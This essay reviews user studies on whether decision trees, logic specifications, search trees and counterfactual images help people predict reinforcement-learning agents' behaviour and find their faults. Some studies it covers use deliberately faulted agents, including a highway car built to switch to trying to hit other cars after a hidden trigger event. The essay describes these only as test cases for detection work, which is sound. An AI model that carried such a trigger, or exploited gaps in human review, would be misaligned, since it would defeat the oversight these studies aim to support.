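Suppose these are the same person before and after reading a tree. Their hit rate has risen from 50 to 90 per cent only because they have become more suspicious of everything. Researchers who test people only on faulty agents cannot distinguish this from a real benefit from the tree, because they have no false alarms to count.

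### Whether people know when they are wrong

A reviewer's confidence is well calibrated if it matches their accuracy, so that 90 per cent of the answers they give with 90 per cent confidence are right. Suppose a well-calibrated reviewer judges 100 agents and is 90 per cent sure about 60 of them and 50 per cent sure about the other 40. The reviewer will make about 6 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second, so a colleague who rechecks only the 40 doubtful cases will see about 20 of the 26 mistakes. If the reviewer had made the same mistakes but been 90 per cent sure every time, the colleague would have had to pick 40 cases at random and would have seen only about 10 of the mistakes.

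Towers and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in every answer. Across all four explanations, participants were "confident" or "very confident" in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only about 38 per cent of those were right. Most people would expect "confident" answers to be right more often than that, though the word has no exact percentage attached. Confidence was somewhat useful for predicting accuracy with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. With the next-action descriptions, "very confident" answers were right only 21 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

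### Comparison groups and the real task

People bring their own expectations to a study, so their scores without an explanation may differ from chance. Participants who saw only a description of the agent's next action answered "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "lose a life" 86 times. They correctly identified the surviving agent 46.5 per cent of the time, probably in part because they answered "survive" so often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

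Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a plain description of the next action. The study by Towers and colleagues had no group without explanations, but its next-action descriptions are a close substitute. Results with the videos were about 24 percentage points higher than with these descriptions, and 28 points higher than chance.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, included proper comparison groups and checked whether a prediction task gives the same results as the task people actually have to do. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right three times out of four and explained its judgements with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients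 it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
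| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Results from the prediction task did not show that similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes. The ratings from the real task were misleading, because people caught fewer mistakes with the explanation they preferred and trusted more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

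People without AI help were right 46 per cent of the time, people who saw only the AI's recommendations 68 per cent, and people who also saw its explanations 74 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the recommendations. Anyone who had copied the AI every time would have scored about 75 per cent.

Judging meals is very different from reviewing a policy, but the likely reason for the mismatch applies to reviewers too. In a prediction task, people have to study the explanation because they can't answer without it. When making a decision, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many did so when the ingredient lists seemed like hard work. A busy reviewer with a long tree and an agent that scores well is also tempted to skip the explanation.

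In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers think that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations. If so, people who talk through a decision tree in an experiment may review it more carefully than they would in ordinary use.

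## Do trees and rules help people predict what an agent will do?

Most researchers who have tested tree explanations on people have asked them to predict what the agent will do. In the experiments so far, small trees have helped people predict ordinary behaviour better than prose has, although people don't always prefer the format that helps them most.

### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay recruited 231 people online to predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane highway. The researchers took the car's policy from 200 highway policies that online workers had written as trees, rather than having the car learn one by trial and error. The tree they chose was of the largest possible size, with seven tests and eight leaves. It stood in for the readable trees that researchers get by hardening differentiable ones.

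Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats:

- a tree
- plain text, which a template generated from the tree
- simplified text, with easier wording and indentation
- a program made of if–else statements, the closest of the four to a rule explanation

The content was the same in all four, so any difference in the results should come from the format.

Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either crashed or reached the finish line, and they could replay it at any time. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options. The options were sequences such as "move right and speed up" or "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead", plus "none of the above". Random guessing would get 0.8 of the four clips right on average. Participants then received the explanation, predicted the car's actions for the same four clips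 again, and filled in a questionnaire about how useful, usable and trustworthy they found the agent.

Participants had to judge from a moving picture which of the tree's conditions held, then follow the policy through more than one decision. This is harder than tracing a cart-pole tree with the numbers already filled in.

### A score that mixes accuracy and confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in every prediction, and the researchers combined the two:

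$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here $\delta$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the confidence, from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). The letters $a$ and $b$ stand for after and before the explanation, and $i$ is the number of the clip. An invented participant might do as follows:

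| Clip | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, 0.6 | right, 0.8 |
| 2 | wrong, 0.8 | right, 0.6 |
| 3 | right, 0.4 | right, 0.8 |
| 4 | wrong, 0.4 | wrong, 0.2 |
| Sum | −0.2 | 2.0 |

The score is 2.0 − (−0.2) = 2.2, out of a possible 8. Of this, 1.4 comes from correcting the second clip and 0.8 from better-placed confidence.

A participant can get a similar score without predicting anything correctly. Someone who gets all four clips wrong with a confidence of 0.8, and then all four wrong again with a confidence of 0.2, scores −0.8 − (−3.2) = 2.4. That person has usefully learned that they don't understand the car, but they still can't predict what it will do. The number of correct answers is therefore easier to interpret.

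### Better predictions, lower ratings

The researchers estimate that people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four clips right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the plain text, after adjusting for how many they had got right beforehand. Those are large differences on a test with four questions. On the combined score, people with the tree did better than people with the simplified text by 2.5 points, and people with the program did better than the same group by 1.4.

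In their ratings, by contrast, participants found the simplified text significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than any other format, and one called it "functionally useless". Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between formats. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, a researcher who collected only ratings would have picked the wrong explanation.

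One participant said that the tree had helped them concentrate on the other car that mattered most to the agent's decisions. Tambwekar and colleagues, in an earlier account of the same experiment, confirm that the closest car was the most important factor. This is only one comment, but it describes how a tree should help readers, by showing them what to focus on.

### Computing experience and the sight of a crash

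Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience with computer science. For people with little experience, the comparison between the tree and the simplified text shifted by about 2.2 points in favour of the text. According to the earlier of the two accounts of the experiment, these people predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree. The later account reports only that their "relative" scores improved, which suggests that the 2.2 points should be subtracted from the tree's general advantage of 2.5, leaving the tree about 0.3 points ahead among inexperienced people.

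On either reading, much of the tree's advantage on this score seems to come from people with some computing background, and there were fewer than 12 of them per format on average. The dependence on computing background is less of a worry if the reviewers are developers, but it isn't safe to assume that passengers or managers would benefit as much.

People whose opening video showed the car reaching the finish line had a more positive attitude towards the agent than those who saw it crash, even though the same policy drove both cars. The video did not significantly change the ratings of usefulness or ease of use, or the prediction score. It may also have affected trust, but the trust ratings did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so the researchers draw no conclusion about it.

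People who saw the crash had direct evidence of a failure, but apparently gained no more from the explanation than the others did. The score might miss some of the video's effect, because it subtracts the result before the explanation from the result after it. Any advantage that seeing the crash gave people at both stages would cancel out.

### No group without an explanation

Everyone predicted the same four clips twice, and people may do better the second time simply because they have had another look. Measuring how much the explanation helped would have required a group that repeated the task without one. The comparison between formats doesn't have this problem, since all four groups repeated the task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this tree was better than prose, but not that it was better than no explanation. The texts may even have made some people's predictions worse.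 One participant complained that the program made them second-guess their first choice.

The results also come from a single policy and four clips, which the researchers chose to show typical behaviour such as slowing down, changing lanes and overtaking. They never asked participants whether the car drove well, what was wrong with it or how to change it. About half of the participants had just watched the car crash, so it would have been natural to ask them why.

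### Trees on the screen while people work

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, compared showing people trees with giving them no explanation. Their agent fetches materials and makes parts for a person who is building a house in the video game Minecraft. The researchers wrote its policy by hand as two trees with four leaves each. The first tree infers what the person is doing. The second uses this to choose the agent's action, and it changes as the house progresses.

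In their first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the agent's current decision, and with the trees on the screen and the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted with multiple-choice questions about three levels of situation awareness, meaning how well a person grasps what is going on around them. The table shows how each explanation compared with none:

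| Level | What the questions were about | Short phrase | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the person and the agent are doing now | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | What the agent can do and which facts it considers | Better | Better |
| Projection | What the agent will do next, or would do if the situation changed | No significant benefit reported | Better |

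Projection is a prediction task, and people did better at it with a tree than without one, which fills the gap in the highway experiment. The technique the researchers used normally hides the game during the questions. If they hid it here, participants had to remember how the agent decides and could not trace a branch of the tree as they answered.

The second experiment had different results. The researchers timed 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft as they built the house with the agent, once under each condition. The researchers classed 13 participants as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast each had built the house alone.

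The novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation. The trees did not make them faster than no explanation, and they were significantly slower with the trees than with the phrase. The experts were slower with explanations than without, and they took longer when the display covered both parts of the agent's policy than when it covered only the choice of action. Participants still rated the agent with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations.

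Paleja and colleagues suspect that reading the explanations took the experts more time than it saved. They had tuned the agent to cooperate well, so an experienced player could probably guess what it would do. The two experiments used different people and different measures, so they don't contradict each other. A developer studying a policy at a desk is in much the same position as the people who watched, while a safety driver in a moving car is more like the people who had to build.

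Neither experiment included a faulty agent. An explanation that wastes an expert's time while the agent cooperates might be worth having when the agent first does something harmful, but timing people with a helpful agent can't show whether it is.

### Describing a policy by its exceptions

A shorter tree might help if reading a full one takes too much effort. Narayanan and colleagues tested trees shortened to show only how a policy differs from one the reader already knows. Participants memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays still if something is in the way. A contrastive tree for a second player had leaves such as "move left" and "same as Alice", while a complete tree gave the action at every leaf.

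The researchers excluded 36 of their 87 participants for failing the practice questions. The rest predicted single moves, choosing from five options. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten.

| Size of complete tree | Size of contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% |
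| Small | Large | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% |

None of these accuracy differences is significant. People were significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the contrastive tree was the larger one. They also found the complete tree easier whenever it was small. The contrastive tree never did significantly better on any measure, even when it was about half the size of the complete one. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have been an extra burden. That would fit Lage and colleagues' finding that separately defined concepts slow readers down.

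The high accuracy shows that people who pass a short test can follow a tree with ten leaves. But four in ten of the people recruited did not pass, and the study had no comparison group that was given no explanation.

They also generated the policies at random, so no move in the maze could count as a failure. They therefore did not test the use of contrastive trees that would interest a reviewer most, which is to compare an agent with the policy its designers intended. The exceptions would then be the agent's failures. For the highway car, a reviewer could hardly miss the failure in an explanation such as "As intended, except that the car keeps its speed when it is closer than 20 metres and the left lane is not free." But the designers would first have to write out the intended policy in full, and the car could then follow that policy directly.

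### When the answer is in the explanation

Some explanations help because they contain the information that researchers later test people on. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises how a team of robots divides up its tasks, using a table of which robots do which task and a list of rules about the order of the tasks. With this summary, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate flowchart for each robot. Of seven ratings, only completeness rose significantly.

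In a second experiment, with 21 people, Boggess and colleagues explained when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. Their explanations included conditions that may matter as well as those that certainly do. Participants answered all three kinds of question better with these explanations than with those from an older method, which gave only the certain conditions. This time, all seven ratings were higher too.

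Both experiments compared one explanation with another, which the researchers had adapted from methods for single agents. Readers of the flowcharts had to work out for themselves how the robots cooperate, and the older method omitted the uncertain conditions. It helps designers to know that people do better when they don't have to piece an answer together, but a reviewer looking for an unknown fault can't tell the designer in advance which question the summary should answer.

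People can also find the right answer in an explanation that means nothing to them. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a surrogate tree for an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and none of them has a known meaning. One question began with "Feature 2 = 6909.615". Someone careful with numbers could follow the tree to the correct leaf for every question without knowing whether a ghost was nearby. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs' lack of known meaning is a limitation.

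They also counted an answer as correct if it matched the surrogate tree, regardless of what the network would have done. A participant who read the highway surrogate that doesn't show the failure to brake, and answered "slow down", would be marked correct even though the car would not slow down.

### From ordinary behaviour to rare failures

Some of the skill people show in these experiments should carry over to failures. A tree covers rare situations in the same way as common ones, so someone who can follow it on an open road can also follow it when the car is boxed in. People did better with the trees on the group of projection questions that Paleja and colleagues asked about changed situations, which supports this to some extent.

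But in a prediction task, the researchers supply the situation. A reviewer who doesn't know what the failure is has to think of the situation, predict the action and recognise that the action is wrong. Suppose one reviewer in ten thinks of the boxed-in car, and 70 per cent of those who correctly predict "keep speed" recognise that it is wrong. If a tree raises the share of correct predictions from 50 to 80 per cent, the share of reviewers who find the fault rises from 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.5 per cent to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6 per cent. Researchers who measured only predictions would report a gain of 30 percentage points, although the share of reviewers who find the fault had risen by about two points.

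This calculation may undervalue trees, because a tree can also help a reviewer think of the situation in the first place. Anyone who reads all eight leaves of the highway car's tree will come across the one for a boxed-in car. Reading that many is realistic, though a participant who only has to predict what the car will do in a clip has no reason to read more than one branch. If people do read whole trees, prediction tasks understate how useful trees are to a reviewer.

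People who can predict an agent's actions may still fail to recognise a bad one. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing how the simple model worked helped people predict its output but not correct its large mistake. More detail doesn't necessarily improve prediction. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw how the eight-fact model worked did worst at predicting its output.

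Rare failures are also unlikely to appear in a short test unless researchers choose the situations deliberately. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose their four clips by hand and offered a crash as a possible answer, but they report totals across the clips, so their results don't show whether the tree helped anyone foresee a crash.

Better prediction of ordinary behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that people will spot a rare failure. Automatic measures that replace prediction tasks can't be a better guide to failures than the tasks themselves. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose such measures of how easily people could work out a policy's actions, because experiments on people are expensive. They report that the measures lead to similar conclusions to user studies.

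Researchers could easily improve the task by drawing half the clips from situations where the agent is known to fail, reporting the results for those clips separately, and asking participants after each prediction whether the action is acceptable.

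## Do explanations help people find what is wrong?

Two experiments based on the game capture the flag are the most direct tests of whether rules and trees help people find faults, and people did badly in both. Other researchers got better results, but they used other kinds of explanation and often asked an easier question.

### Approving rules that let the robot lose

Siu and colleagues found no outside test in the 25 papers they reviewed, so they ran their own. They gave 62 people sets of rules for a team of robots and asked whether a team that obeyed the rules would be certain to win. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. The rules were formulas in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to temporal logic's "always" and "eventually".

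A simplified, invented example shows what the participants had to do. A blue robot starts in column 1 of row 1 and wins by reaching column 8 of the same row. A red player stands in column 5 of row 3 and catches any robot that enters a neighbouring square. The specification is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\text{row} \neq 3) \land \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(\text{column} = 8 \land \text{row} = 1)$$

In words, the robot must stay out of row 3 for 30 steps and be in column 8 of row 1 at some point during those steps. A path straight along row 1 meets these conditions and wins. A path that goes through row 2 also meets them, but it takes the robot right past the red player, so the specification is invalid. A person who pictures only the straight path will still approve it. Replacing "row ≠ 3" with "row = 1" would make the specification valid.

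Each participant judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. They could call each one valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed blue to lose. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants had first worked through an introduction to the notation and practice questions in all three formats, and they earned money for each correct answer.

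On average, participants got 45 per cent of the answers right. Random guessing among the three options would score 33 per cent, but approving every specification without reading it would score about 50 per cent, because half of the 60 were valid.

People did no better when specifications were shown as trees than as raw formulas, and English text did not help significantly either, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder, though every specification was fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

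This experiment is the best evidence so far that people cannot always validate what they can read, but it applies only partly to policy trees. Its trees set out conditions that many different paths could meet, so readers had to imagine more than they would with the highway car's tree.

Participants tended to make the dangerous mistake of accepting a faulty specification as valid. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

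The thirteen participants familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques that engineers use to specify and check systems, did only slightly better. Greater familiarity went with higher scores, but the correlation was weak (0.28). These experts were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence was little help in deciding which judgements to recheck. In the experts' defence, Siu and colleagues point out that such experts rarely check specifications by hand in their normal work.

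### Drawing paths before answering

If people approve a specification after picturing one good path, making them look at more paths might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people. The robot now had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player, and each participant judged ten specifications.

Two of the three groups had to draw paths before they could answer. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification to approve it, or one losing path that obeyed it to reject it. For one of these groups, the software checked every path and refused those that broke the rules. The control group did not have to draw paths, but all three groups had scratch paper.

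| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and all were better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Hurley's overall average of 65 per cent isn't comparable with Siu's 45, because Hurley's participants chose between two answers, while Siu's chose among three and got no credit if they rejected a specification for the wrong reason. Hurley's analysis also leaves out eight people who had stopped trying, four of them from the control group.

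The experiment had only 13 to 15 people left in each group, so it could easily have missed a benefit of ten percentage points. A much larger benefit seems unlikely, even though the people who drew paths spent nearly twice as long on the task.

The drawings suggest why the extra work helped so little. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When a specification was unsafe, people who correctly rejected it were less likely than those who wrongly approved it to have drawn paths that obeyed it. Some who rejected it had apparently drawn a losing path that the specification didn't allow, so they reached the right answer from an invalid counterexample. Those who approved it had often drawn valid winning paths, but these don't rule out a losing path.

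One participant had a better method: imagining a robot that wanted to be caught and asking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases or having software produce them. The solver that checked the simplified Pong game produced one when it found a losing start.

The tendency to approve unsafe specifications did not significantly recur in this experiment. Approval required three drawings and rejection only one, which may have discouraged approval, though that wouldn't explain the control group's results.

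### Trees that show what the agent expects

The more encouraging studies of trees concern search trees, which record the predictions of an agent that plans. Before each decision, the agent predicts what would follow from each of several actions, and from further actions after those, and estimates how good the results would be.

A policy tree shows which action the agent takes in each situation. A search tree also shows what the agent expects to happen. Suppose the highway car planned two seconds ahead instead of following its policy tree. At second 11, its search tree might include these two branches:

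```
Gap 19 metres, speed 30
|-- keep speed:     gap 18 --> keep speed: gap 17   total reward 0.80
|-- ease off to 29: gap 19 --> keep speed: gap 19   total reward 0.72
```

A reviewer can check each step against common knowledge. A car moving one metre per second faster than the car ahead should close the gap by one metre every second. If the tree predicted that the gap would grow to 25 metres, anyone could see that something was wrong without knowing what a good driver would do.

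Here, however, the car tailgates even though every prediction is correct, because it looks only two seconds ahead and its reward has no term for distance. A search tree therefore makes wrong predictions much easier to spot than a wrong reward. A careful reader might notice that the car compares its options only by speed, but would have to know that distance should also count.

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) examined an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game they built with StarCraft II. The two players buy buildings that produce troops in two lanes, and the troops march and fight by themselves. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases. The agent plans two rounds ahead, which is one minute of play.

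Five people looked for flaws for about four hours in total. Three had developed the software and two had designed the agent. They chose 13 games that the agent had lost and concentrated on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. They found several predictions that the rules of the game make impossible:

- A damaged base regained health.
- Troops appeared although their owner had no building that could produce them.
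- The number of troops in one lane depended on purchases in the other.
- The game continued after the agent had lost a base.

After finding the health error, the team wrote a script to search for others like it. In four of the six lost games they searched, the agent made the same error in its last decision before defeat.

These flaws are real, because they contradict the rules of the game. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the search tree helped. The five people had built the system and knew that the agent had lost every game they looked at. It also helped that the agent plans with named quantities, such as health and numbers of troops. If it planned with unlabelled numbers, nobody could check its tree in this way.

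Lam and colleagues argue that if an agent doesn't plan, explanations let people judge only its decisions as a whole, and that people can rarely tell whether a strong agent's decision in a complex game is bad. This is a fair criticism of many explanations, but less so of a policy tree, since a reader of the highway car's tree can see that the car never brakes.

### Writing a rule for the computer to check

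In the capture-the-flag experiments, people read a rule and had to imagine everything it allowed. In *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022), the reviewer instead writes a rule describing something that should never happen in Tug of War, and a computer searches the agent's predictions for cases where it happens. The paper adapted this approach, called CheckList, from a method for testing language software.

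The reviewer can write three kinds of rule. The first checks a single predicted state, for example "there are troops but no building to produce them". The second compares a state with the next one, for example "the base has more health than before". The third tests for symmetry, which means that swapping the two lanes should also swap them in the agent's prediction.

The developers tried this on one game lost by an agent that usually won 80 to 90 per cent of its games. The agent had made 103,520 predictions of what would follow a pair of moves. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's top base gained more than five points of health. A rule about immortals, a type of troop, found 663 states in which they appeared without a suitable building, while the same rule for banelings, another type, found only two. The developers suspect this is because the agent rarely bought immortals and so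 had little experience of them.

Such counts help a developer decide where the agent needs more training. They also show that an agent can make a great many false predictions and still win most of its games. Some of these false predictions may never lead to a failure.

Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning then tried the method. None of them knew the game or the agent. After a half-hour tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of the two-hour session. The researchers judged that 98 of these followed from the rules of the game, 12 described something merely suspicious and 16 were mistaken. About two-thirds of the usable rules were original rather than adapted from the examples the students had seen.

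The students found flaws that the researchers hadn't known about. But this study had no comparison group either, and the 98 correct rules can't be counted as 98 flaws, because an agent may never break a correct rule. The result does show that people with a little training can say what shouldn't happen in an unfamiliar game. That seems much easier than working out everything a formula permits.

The division of labour is sensible, since a computer can go through 100,000 predictions and a person would tire. But like the solver in the Pong proof, the computer checks only what someone thought to specify.

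### The same tree with a review procedure

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether people learn more from a search tree if they follow a fixed procedure. They based the procedure on the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised for assessing people's decisions.

The researchers recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play Tug of War and then examined parts of its search tree at two decision points, each of which contained five errors. The errors came from the agent's real predictions, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle for people to notice. Participants knew beforehand that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems.

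Thirty-three people were assigned by coin toss to the procedure. They wrote down what the agent had just done, why they thought it had done it and what they would change. They then worked through the tree, answering the same questions about each problem, and had to finish each row before starting another. They could also give each problem a label of their own. The other 32 people answered fewer questions and moved around the tree as they liked.

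| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Precision of the reports | 18% | 12% |

Precision here is the credit a person earned for real errors divided by the number of problems they reported. People who followed the procedure found more errors and were also more precise, even though people usually find more errors by reporting more indiscriminately. Those who followed the procedure did better on each of the ten errors. The low precision is less bad than it looks, because people sometimes reported the same error twice, and the researchers had told them that anything they considered a problem counted as one.

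Both groups saw the same tree, so the experiment tests the procedure and not the tree. It can't show which part of the procedure helped. The people who followed it spent longer on the task, answered more questions and had the labels, and any of these could explain the benefit.

Participants without the procedure found, on average, less than one of the ten errors in the tree they were shown, even though some of the errors were exaggerated and the participants knew this kind of game and knew that the agent would lose. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were probably too short. That is plausible, but working reviewers are often short of time too.

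One likely reason extra work helped here, when it hadn't helped Hurley's participants, is that going through a tree row by row takes the reader past every place where an error could be. People who drew paths chose which ones to draw, so those who expected a specification to be safe could draw three winning paths without encountering the losing one.

### Pictures of a slightly different game

People have found faults most successfully with counterfactual state explanations, which don't use trees or rules. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, asked people which of two agents playing the video game Space Invaders had a malfunction. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship, because the researchers had hidden that part of the screen from it during training. It scored about as well as the normal agent,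 and its play showed few signs of the fault.

The explanations showed a screen from the game next to a counterfactual image, a slightly altered version of that screen on which the agent would have chosen a different action. Highlights marked the differences. If moving an alien changes the agent's action, the agent's choice presumably depends on that alien. In the faulty agent's counterfactual images, the ship was always in the same position as on the original screen.

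Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and gave a first answer. They then went through 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and ticked the objects the agent seemed to respond to. After seeing a chart that added up their ticks, they answered again. Half of the participants saw altered screens that a neural network had generated. The other half saw the most similar real screen, from a store of 25 million, on which the agent had acted differently.

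| Type of image | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Exact fault, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screen | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Most similar real screen | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody named the exact fault after watching only the videos. Someone guessing at random would pick both the right agent and the right fault 12.5 per cent of the time, so the 17 per cent with real screens is only slightly above chance.

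No group answered twice without an explanation, but the group shown real screens largely makes up for this. They had the same videos, questions and chart, and did not improve (their fall from 63 to 47 per cent was not statistically significant). The improvement with generated screens therefore came from the images, not from a second attempt.

The comparison also shows that an accurate explanation can be unhelpful. The real screens showed the game exactly as it was, while the generated ones were sometimes blurred or missing a bullet. But the most similar real screen often differed from the original in many ways, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered.

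The task favoured the images. The participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, and they chose the fault from four objects it might be blind to. The researchers tried and rejected several other faults before choosing the ship, some because people could see them too easily. They also chose a setting for the faulty agent to make the changes in its images easy to see. The result is strong evidence that people can use such images to recognise one particular fault, but weaker evidence that the images would help a reviewer who has a single agent and no list of possible faults.

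### Choosing which clips to watch

Someone who suspects a fault needs a way to test the suspicion. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in *ASQ-IT*, built a tool for this on a highway simulator. The reviewer uses menus to describe a kind of situation, and the software finds recorded clips that match. Suppose a reviewer wants to see the car start in lane 1 behind another vehicle and remain behind one until it reaches lane 4. The software turns this into a formula:

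$$(\text{lane}_1 \land \text{behind}) \land \mathbf{X}(\text{behind}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{lane}_4)$$

Here **X** means "from the next step" and **U** means "until". The reviewer never has to read the formula. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a longer account of the tool, explains why the developers switched to menus. They first let people type requests for a game about a frog, but requests like "The Frog can jump longer" were too vague to use in a search.

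Forty people recruited online matched queries to clips and descriptions, with four options per question. About 90 per cent of the participants answered correctly on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on what happens between the start and end of the clip.

In a smaller experiment on finding faults, the researchers built cars that drove normally until a certain event, such as being in lane 2 below another car on the screen, and then switched to a different policy. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the event. Eight used the query tool, and the other five watched up to 40 clips that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS had chosen for importance and variety.

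In one task, participants chose the event from a list of four. All eight people who used the query tool eventually chose correctly, and most of them were sure as soon as they had looked up the correct option. The people who were given selected clips had to hope that the right event would appear, and they said they mostly based their answers on what they had seen most often.

The other task was harder. The researchers told participants that the car had begun trying to hit other cars, and showed them two clips of it. Participants had to guess which event triggered this and then check their guess. Of the eight people with the query tool, six revised their first guess, four of those six got closer to the answer, and four of the eight identified the exact event. Only one of the five people with selected clips revised her guess, and she made it worse. Three of the five had the correct idea at some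 point but gave it up for a vaguer one.

Thirteen people are too few for firm conclusions, and a researcher sat with each of them and encouraged them to think aloud. But their approach makes sense, because checking a suspicion requires seeing the agent in a situation that could prove it wrong, and a fixed set of clips may not include one. The researchers who read the Pong agent's tree ran a similar check by making the opponent's paddle invisible.

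The menus limit what a reviewer can ask about. The forty people mostly mentioned the car's speed and its distance from other cars when Amitai and colleagues asked them what was missing. A reviewer could therefore ask for clips of the car behind another vehicle, but not specifically for clips of it tailgating.

### One fault or every fault

According to Rachum and colleagues, nobody has directly compared methods of explanation on a controlled set of faults. The tasks in these studies differ too much for their scores to show which method is best, but the studies do give some idea of what makes faults easier to find.

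The biggest difference is probably between finding a fault and making sure that there are none. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 23 per cent chance of finding each of ten errors, the average for Khanna's participants who used the procedure. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or about 93 per cent, but the chance of finding all ten is 0.23¹⁰, or about one in 2.4 million. In practice the chances are not independent, since some errors are hard for everybody. One of Khanna's ten was missed by all 32 people who worked without the procedure.

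The five developers who studied the Tug of War agent only had to find some flaws, and nobody knows how many they missed. Olson's participants had to recognise one flaw. But a person who approves a capture-the-flag specification has to rule out every losing path, and so does anyone who declares a policy safe to use.

Expertise helps reviewers find errors when it is in the task rather than the notation. Siu's experts knew the notation, which was of little use for noticing that a path passes too close to a red player. The people who found errors in search trees knew the game or had just learned its rules, and understanding a fact such as "bases don't regain health" takes no training in logic. For the highway car, a driving instructor who has spent ten minutes learning to read a tree might well be a better reviewer than a logician who doesn't drive. None of these studies directly compared the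 two kinds of expertise.

What people know beforehand also matters. Khanna, Olson and Amitai told their participants that something was wrong, and Lam's team knew that the agent had lost. Siu's and Hurley's participants had to decide for themselves whether there was a fault. A person who expects a fault keeps looking after the first reassuring example, much as the warning about unusual apartments made people look again at the price.

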